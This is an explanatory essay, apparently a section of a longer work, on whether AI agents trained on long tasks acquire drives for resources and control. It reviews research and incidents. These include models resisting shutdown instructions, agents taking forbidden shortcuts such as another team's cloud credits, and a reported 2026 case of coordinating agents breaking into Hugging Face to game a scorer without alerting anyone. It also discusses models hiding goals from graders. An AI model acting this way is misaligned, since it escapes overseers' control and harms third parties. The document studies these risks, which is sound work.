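Developers try to train AI agents not to lie, grab resources or resist shutdown. Evolution often favoured such behaviour, since dominant males in many species father more young. This difference seems to make AI agents less likely than people to behave this way.

People have long faced penalties for visible ambition too, both among foragers and in modern offices. These penalties may have made people more modest, but they also gave ambitious people a reason to hide their ambition. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* suggests that selection made some people honest, rather than just careful liars, because their ancestors needed to look honest long before they could judge when a lie was safe. A model that already understands its graders may skip that stage.

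Training that punishes an agent when graders catch it cheating can discourage obvious cheating but strengthen subtle forms. Suppose an agent succeeds at 50 per cent of its tasks by permitted methods and would succeed at 70 per cent with a forbidden shortcut, but scores nothing when graders catch the shortcut. If they catch an obvious form of it 80 per cent of the time, that form succeeds in only 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 per cent of attempts, so training will discourage it. If they catch a subtle form 10 per cent of the time, it succeeds in 63 per cent, so training will strengthen it. Graders would have to catch a form more than about 29 per cent of the time to make it worse than the permitted methods.

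Redwood Research describes a similar process on a larger scale. If developers repeatedly train against each kind of misbehaviour they notice, they may favour models that care about the long run and can wait. Another Redwood Research post explains why, using the example of a competent model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future. The model would behave well in training so that developers would put it to work, which would let it influence the future. Training would favour this model for its good behaviour, even though nobody had rewarded an interest in paperclips.

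Boudry and Friederich accept that an already selfish agent might hide its selfishness from its breeders, but they object that the argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. This objection works against Hendrycks, whose argument needs selfishness to build up over many generations, but not against the paperclip example, where the model has an odd goal and hides it because concealment helps. That goal only has to arise once and survive further training. Nobody knows how often this would happen, but it probably depends on whether the model learns its goals before or after it understands how training works.

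Penalties should still help when graders can see most of what an agent does. They also help when the agent hasn't learned to tell whether it is being watched, since it may then learn to avoid the forbidden act everywhere. Human behavior gives some reason for optimism about this, because many people feel ashamed of cheating even when nobody could find out.

### What models take from human writing

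A language model starts out with little besides human culture, which an evolved creature from another planet wouldn't share at all. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) describes how unusual this is. A person who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns where the queue leads, but she won't join it unless she wants ice cream or wants to fit in. When a language model learns that a certain word comes next in a text, it also becomes more likely to produce that word itself. Pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, so the model doesn't need a reason to imitate anyone.

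Byrnes thinks a model that imitates human behaviour also picks up human-like habits and desires. If he is right, a language model could acquire people's taste for status and money without any selection for it, along with their scruples, loyalties and willingness to stop. This would make it more like a person than the comparison with evolution suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, remarking in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that you don't have to become drunk to predict what a drunk person will say. A model might predict friendly people accurately while having quite different motives, or none. Imitation therefore doesn't prove that a model shares people's motives, though it still might.

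Pretraining seems to supply most of what a language model can do. Byrnes illustrates this with partly made-up numbers for the probability that a model gets a difficult mathematical proof right. The probability might be 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after training on ratings of its answers, and 30 per cent after training on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining then accounts for about 156 of the 164 doublings in probability, and the last stage for only five. But the last stage turns a model that nearly always fails into one that succeeds in almost a third of its attempts, so developers have a strong reason to do more of it.

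Byrnes is particularly worried about this last stage. Training on ratings removes rude and incoherent behaviour, but it can't distinguish a model that is nice from one that is nice only until it has an opportunity to behave otherwise. Suppose that 60 per cent of a model's tendencies are nice and stay nice, 2 per cent are nice only until such an opportunity comes, and 38 per cent are visibly bad. If training removes everything visibly bad, the first two shares become about 97 and 3 per cent, but their ratio is still 30 to 1. Byrnes argues that training on results can make the ratio worse, because it selects for success by any means that the check doesn't rule out.

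### Why long tasks could make habits broad

This last stage is an example of outcome-based reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a successful final result. A simple version changes the weights after each attempt as follows:

θ ← θ + α (R − b) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and α for the size of the change. R is the result, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and b is the average result on such tasks. At step t the agent was in situation sₜ and took action aₜ, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability it gave to that action. ∇ gives the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely, and Σ adds up these directions over all the steps. R − b is positive after a success, which makes every action in the attempt more likely in similar situations, and negative after a failure, which makes every action less likely.

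The formula gives each step in an attempt the same credit, whether or not it helped. Useless steps occur in successes and failures alike, so their effects roughly cancel out over many attempts, while steps that improve the chance of success become more likely. The formula doesn't account for how a step helped. If an agent needs a file it can't open, it may ask for permission or use a password it has found, and training makes both more likely when only the final result counts.

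Agents practise such habits more on longer tasks. If each step has a 2 per cent chance of running into an obstacle, such as a missing permission or a full disk, an agent will meet at least one obstacle in about 18 per cent of 10-step tasks and about 98 per cent of 200-step tasks. An agent that does only short tasks can therefore often succeed without learning to deal with obstacles, but one that does long tasks rarely can.

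Varied training then favours habits that help with many kinds of task. If an agent trains equally on twenty kinds, a trick that helps with only one is useful in a twentieth of the agent's attempts, while getting wider access or more computing power might help with all twenty. If both improve the chance of success by the same amount where they apply, training will strengthen the general habit about twenty times as fast at first. An agent that reasons in words could also learn a general line of thought, such as asking what it still needs, who controls that and how to get it. This reasoning would prepare the agent for tasks unlike any in its training, so it is a more plausible route to a broad drive than a collection of separate habits.

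Developers can weaken this effect. If they deduct points for the time and computing power the agent uses, collecting more than it needs will lower its score. If they leave anything worth taking out of the simulated workplace, the agent can't learn to take such things there, but it also won't learn to leave them alone. Some of these habits are desirable, since an assistant that asks for the access it needs is more useful than one that gives up. A habit may also appear only in familiar settings, such as programming. To call it a drive comparable to the human desire for money, we would need to see it guide behaviour in unrelated situations, and preferably persist for a while where it no longer helped.

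The size of the task also matters after training. Redwood Research suggests that a reward-seeking model told to advance AI research as a whole would have more use for control than one told to improve a small part of it on a small budget. Companies could divide large projects into such pieces, but the pieces would work together less well. Companies will therefore be tempted to assign larger tasks, which give agents more reasons to acquire resources.

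### Strange motives and safe behaviour

Carlsmith, who wrote his 2025 essay shortly before joining Anthropic and spoke only for himself, thinks trained models may well have strange motives but does not think this necessarily makes them unsafe. He thinks strange motives are disastrous mainly in an agent that has long-term goals and the power to pursue them without limit. Few people need such an agent. A company may want one that works towards a result for several years, but it has no obvious commercial reason to want one that cares about the whole future of the universe.

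Carlsmith also objects to the idea that one ambitious desire among many would be enough to make an agent seize power. The agent would weigh that desire against its dislike of the methods, its fear of failing and its satisfaction with what it could get by cooperating. Yudkowsky and Soares can ignore these considerations only if taking over involves almost no effort or risk, as might be true for a vastly superior intelligence. It would be harder and riskier for the less powerful systems that Carlsmith hopes will help with safety research.

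On his account, the motives that matter most for safety are those that make an agent refuse certain actions. An agent with a rule against lying checks whether what it is about to say is a lie. It doesn't try to reduce the number of lies in the world, and it would refuse to lie now even if refusing led it to tell five lies later. Similarly, an agent could follow instructions now, including an instruction to shut down, without trying to make sure it will be around to follow more. An instruction to make money would then come with an instruction to obey the law, and the agent would need to care about both.

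Such refusals don't have to come from human-like feelings. Carlsmith compares them to image recognition. Programs that recognize cats make some mistakes no person would, and specially altered pictures can fool them, but the programs are still reliable enough for many uses. An agent's reasons for refusing to seize power could likewise be quite unlike ours, as long as it refused in the situations it actually met. Safety is therefore easier to achieve than a perfect match with human values.

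The weak point of the comparison is that a cat picture doesn't usually search for a way to fool the program. An agent trying hard to make money will keep looking for profitable plans, and its rules will fail to forbid some of them, such as a harmful but legal scheme. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and adds that strange motives make it harder to predict where a rule will fail. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AI systems more intelligent than people. If developers have to do so with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to something safer.

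## Have trained AI agents developed general drives for resources and control?

Training on long tasks could teach an AI agent to gather access, money or computing power wherever it works. Three kinds of behaviour would be increasingly strong evidence that this has happened. In task-bound behaviour, an agent takes resources or access as a step in its task, as a plumber might borrow a neighbour's wrench to stop a leak. In carry-over, a tendency learned on some tasks also appears in unrelated ones, as if the plumber started borrowing things at social events too. In free-standing pursuit, the agent seeks resources or control when no task calls for them, as if the plumber filled his garage with tools he'll never use.

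Only carry-over and free-standing pursuit resemble the human desire for money or status, and nearly all the evidence about AI agents so far is of task-bound pursuit. Even that evidence has several possible explanations. A model may be playing a role that the prompt suggests, or it may have misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. Training may have made it so persistent that it keeps trying when it should stop. Or it may have worked out that a resource would help it complete the task.

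### Early experiments

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. They rewarded the agents only for hiding or for finding others. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could move. The agents weren't trained on text, so they couldn't have been imitating characters from stories. But their behaviour was specific to the game, since ramps mattered only because seekers could use them to get in.

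In 2023, Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games with labels showing which choices harmed others or gained power. Agents trained to score points harmed others more and gained more power than agents that chose at random. Such stories often reward ambition, so the result shows that agents learn to seek power when doing so earns points.

### Orders to stop

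Later research has mostly tested language models, often by trying to switch them off. In a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, models working through a series of maths problems were told partway through that asking for the next question would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on AI scheming, reports that some models sabotaged the shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to.

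The models were instructed to solve problems, but another instruction would stop them from doing so. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a follow-up analysis which found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of the resistance to shutdown, and that the resistance depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that most of the results from twelve of the models could count against widespread resistance. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for why some models ignored a clear instruction, but a habit of finishing tasks would explain this without any wish to survive.

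*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) found more resistance in a more realistic setting. Seven models looked after a Linux system, and a security alert sometimes interrupted them with an instruction to abandon their task. The alert included the correct verification code. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of the alerts and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast scored zero for this kind of resistance.

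Each model that refused gave its own reason and kept to it in every version of the test. Claude treated the alert as a possible trick because it arrived as a user message rather than a system message, the channel reserved for whoever deploys the model. GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message. People do try to trick models with false claims of authority, so caution is a reasonable explanation. A model that won't obey a genuine order to stop is still a safety problem, but that doesn't mean it has a drive to stay in control. A follow-up could send the order through a channel that the model accepts. If the model complied, suspicion would explain the earlier refusals, and if it gave a new excuse, a drive to continue would become more likely.

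### Shortcuts at work

Azarm and colleagues also looked for agents that took more access or resources than they needed. Each model worked through the same sequence of ten tasks ten times in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models. A language model acting as judge flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those judgments. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases look more like confusion than power-seeking, since it saw the names of later tasks and started on them unasked, guessing what they involved. The true rates could be somewhat higher, because the judge ignored unnecessary administrator privileges where using them was standard practice.

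In two of the conditions, the researchers told the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests. A strong drive for self-preservation should have made the models seek more power under this threat. But the judge flagged 1.0 per cent of tasks with only the threat, compared with 2.0 per cent with neither the threat nor a warning about cheating. When Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate was too low, it went back to fix earlier failures and gave the threshold as its reason. This may be mild self-preservation, but the model was doing more of the work it had been assigned.

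Power-seeking was more common on longer tasks. The judge flagged 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 per cent of those that took five or fewer. Much of this gap arises because longer tasks give an agent more chances to overstep, though persistence may also contribute. The rate per turn is about 0.5 per cent for the long tasks and at least 0.2 per cent for the short ones.

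Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested more directly whether agents take things because those things are useful. They gave ten models seven realistic computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's cloud budget. Each task had eight versions, and each model tried each version three times. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The table shows six versions, with 210 runs in each. Some percentages are calculated from the differences between versions that the paper reports.

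| Version of the task | Runs in which agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

Higher stakes did not lead to more shortcuts, although they should have if the models had been acting out a drama. Vague rules did lead to more, so ambiguity explains some of the behaviour, but not the highest rate, which occurred under a clear ban when the official procedure could not work. In most of the cases that a later review confirmed, the agent had tried the official procedure first. This fits either learned persistence or a simple plan to get the task done.

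In these studies, the comparison between useful and useless shortcuts comes closest to testing whether agents pursue resources for their own sake. When agents had permission to take something that wouldn't help them, they took it in only about one run out of 210. People with a comparable chance to pocket extra money would probably take it far more often. However, cloud credits that vanish at the end of a short exercise may be a poor test of what an agent would do with lasting resources.

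Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Both could have moved the credits, which supports Thorstad's point that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts on blocked tasks from 13 of 18 runs to 4. This large a drop suggests that these agents were not firmly determined to get the resources.

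### The July 2026 break-in

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

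OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. The test's designers estimate that agents can't break into 30 to 40 per cent of the targets in the way the instructions require. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of these joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

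Many of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They could already produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also check the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers. Instead they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

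METR had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. Most showed several motives. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal all the causes of its behaviour. But the emphasis on scoring also appears in the agents' messages and in the projects they organized.

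This is evidence, on a very large scale, of agents seeking access for a particular task. They took credentials and gained access to other people's computers because these might help them pass a test. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test's targets. It seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection, although its record ends soon afterwards. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had a reason to continue.

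Agents also sought general abilities that might be useful to the whole group, and some explored without a clear idea of what they would find. They worked on problems that made no difference to their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation. Redwood Research had expected copies of a grade-seeking model not to share a goal, but these copies cooperated. The investigators found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and no agent did so.

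The agents knew which methods the test allowed, and many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so ambiguous instructions don't explain how the trouble began. Once they were exchanging messages, though, they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained in how to collaborate in certain cases.

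Persistence and planning together explain the agents' behaviour best. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents planned in detail, but most of their plans were aimed at getting a passing score. Role-play is a weak explanation for days of technical work on a scoring system, though the agents' excited talk about their "collective" may come partly from fiction. The investigators also found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the exercise.

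There is one hint that agents learned a generally useful method in training and then applied it to unrelated work. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May 2026, and OpenAI has said that this happened during training too. But the earlier tasks may have been similar to the later ones, or the agents could have worked out the idea afresh each time. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning strengthened it.

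### Does reinforcement learning make models seek power elsewhere?

He et al. (2025) compared language models trained by different kinds of reinforcement. Some had learned mainly from human ratings, and others from direct reinforcement for solving problems. The researchers wrote 76 scenarios to test for responses such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour and deceiving people. But these were finished models, and models from different developers also differ in size, data and safety training. Any of these could explain a difference in their answers.

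Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this problem by giving the same scenarios to a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. Its developers had trained it in three stages: imitating good answers, learning to prefer better answers to worse ones, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. After the imitation stage, 25.0 per cent of the model's answers showed instrumental behaviour of the kinds tested. This rose to 38.2 per cent after the preference stage and 46.1 per cent at step 200 of the reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. A larger model from the same family fell from 35.5 per cent after imitation to 22.4 per cent at the end.

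This comes closest to a test of carry-over, because the scenarios had little to do with solving maths problems. The result counts against the idea that any reinforcement for success makes a model more inclined to seek power. But an agent solving a maths problem has almost nothing to acquire, so this training gave the model little chance to learn that resources are useful. We therefore can't infer much from it about agents trained on long tasks in which extra access often helps.

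The early rise is also uncertain. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers at the peak, which is about what chance would produce when nearly half the answers count as instrumental. They agreed on 88 per cent at the end, so the low final figure is more reliable. However, part of the fall may have occurred because some of the later responses ended before the model reached a plan. Each response was limited to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and this kind of training often makes models reason at greater length before they answer.

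Role-play is a particular concern because the model only had to describe what it would do. In one scenario, it is organizing a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. It then has to say whether it would consider subtle ways of handling them, including steps people might not notice at once. A model could give a devious answer because the wording seems to call for one. Alparslan and colleagues found that differences in prompt framing explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. That makes framing an unlikely cause of the change during training, but it doesn't show that the model would carry out what it described.

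### How to isolate a learned drive

An experiment on this question would have to control what the agent learns, which none of these studies did. Researchers could train three identical copies of a model on long programming tasks of similar difficulty. The first copy's tasks would often require it to obtain extra access or computing power. The second would start with everything it needed, so gathering more would never help. The third copy's tasks would require many repeated attempts but no extra resources, so it would learn only persistence.

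All three copies would then do unrelated work, such as planning a conference, with clear rules and no dramatic story. They would find spare money or access that they had permission to take. In some runs these resources would help with the work. In others the researchers would tell the copies that the resources were useless and would disappear when the task ended. A planner should take the resources only when they help. The copy trained for persistence might break rules when it got stuck, but it should not collect useless resources. If the copy that had learned to gather resources was the only one that kept collecting useless ones, it would have acquired something like the human attachment to money.

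Such an attachment might last longer in a model than in an animal. A chimpanzee can learn that its tokens no longer buy food, but a model's weights usually stay fixed once its developers deploy it. It could stop gathering resources when that proved pointless in one task, then start again in the next.

The experiment would need many runs because this behaviour is rare. If the other copies took useless resources in 0.5 per cent of runs and the copy with the drive did so in 3 per cent, researchers would need about 430 runs of each copy for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. They would also have to repeat the training several times, since a single copy might develop an unusual preference by chance.

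Control needs a slightly different test, because safety training may have taught a model to deny wanting it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes checking whether a model decides consistently when given conflicting roles. For example, a model could decide whether a company should replace an old AI system with a better one, first as the old system and then as the new one. If, on the same facts, it favoured whichever system it was playing, it would show a bias towards itself. Role-play could also produce this bias, so researchers would have to compare the three copies here too.

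To test whether an agent pursues resources for their own sake, placing useless resources in the middle of ordinary work would be better than giving it a budget and no task. The agent would have something else to do and no hint that anyone was interested in what it took. Without a task, a language model would still need some prompt to start it, and a prompt inviting it to do whatever it likes also invites it to play a character.
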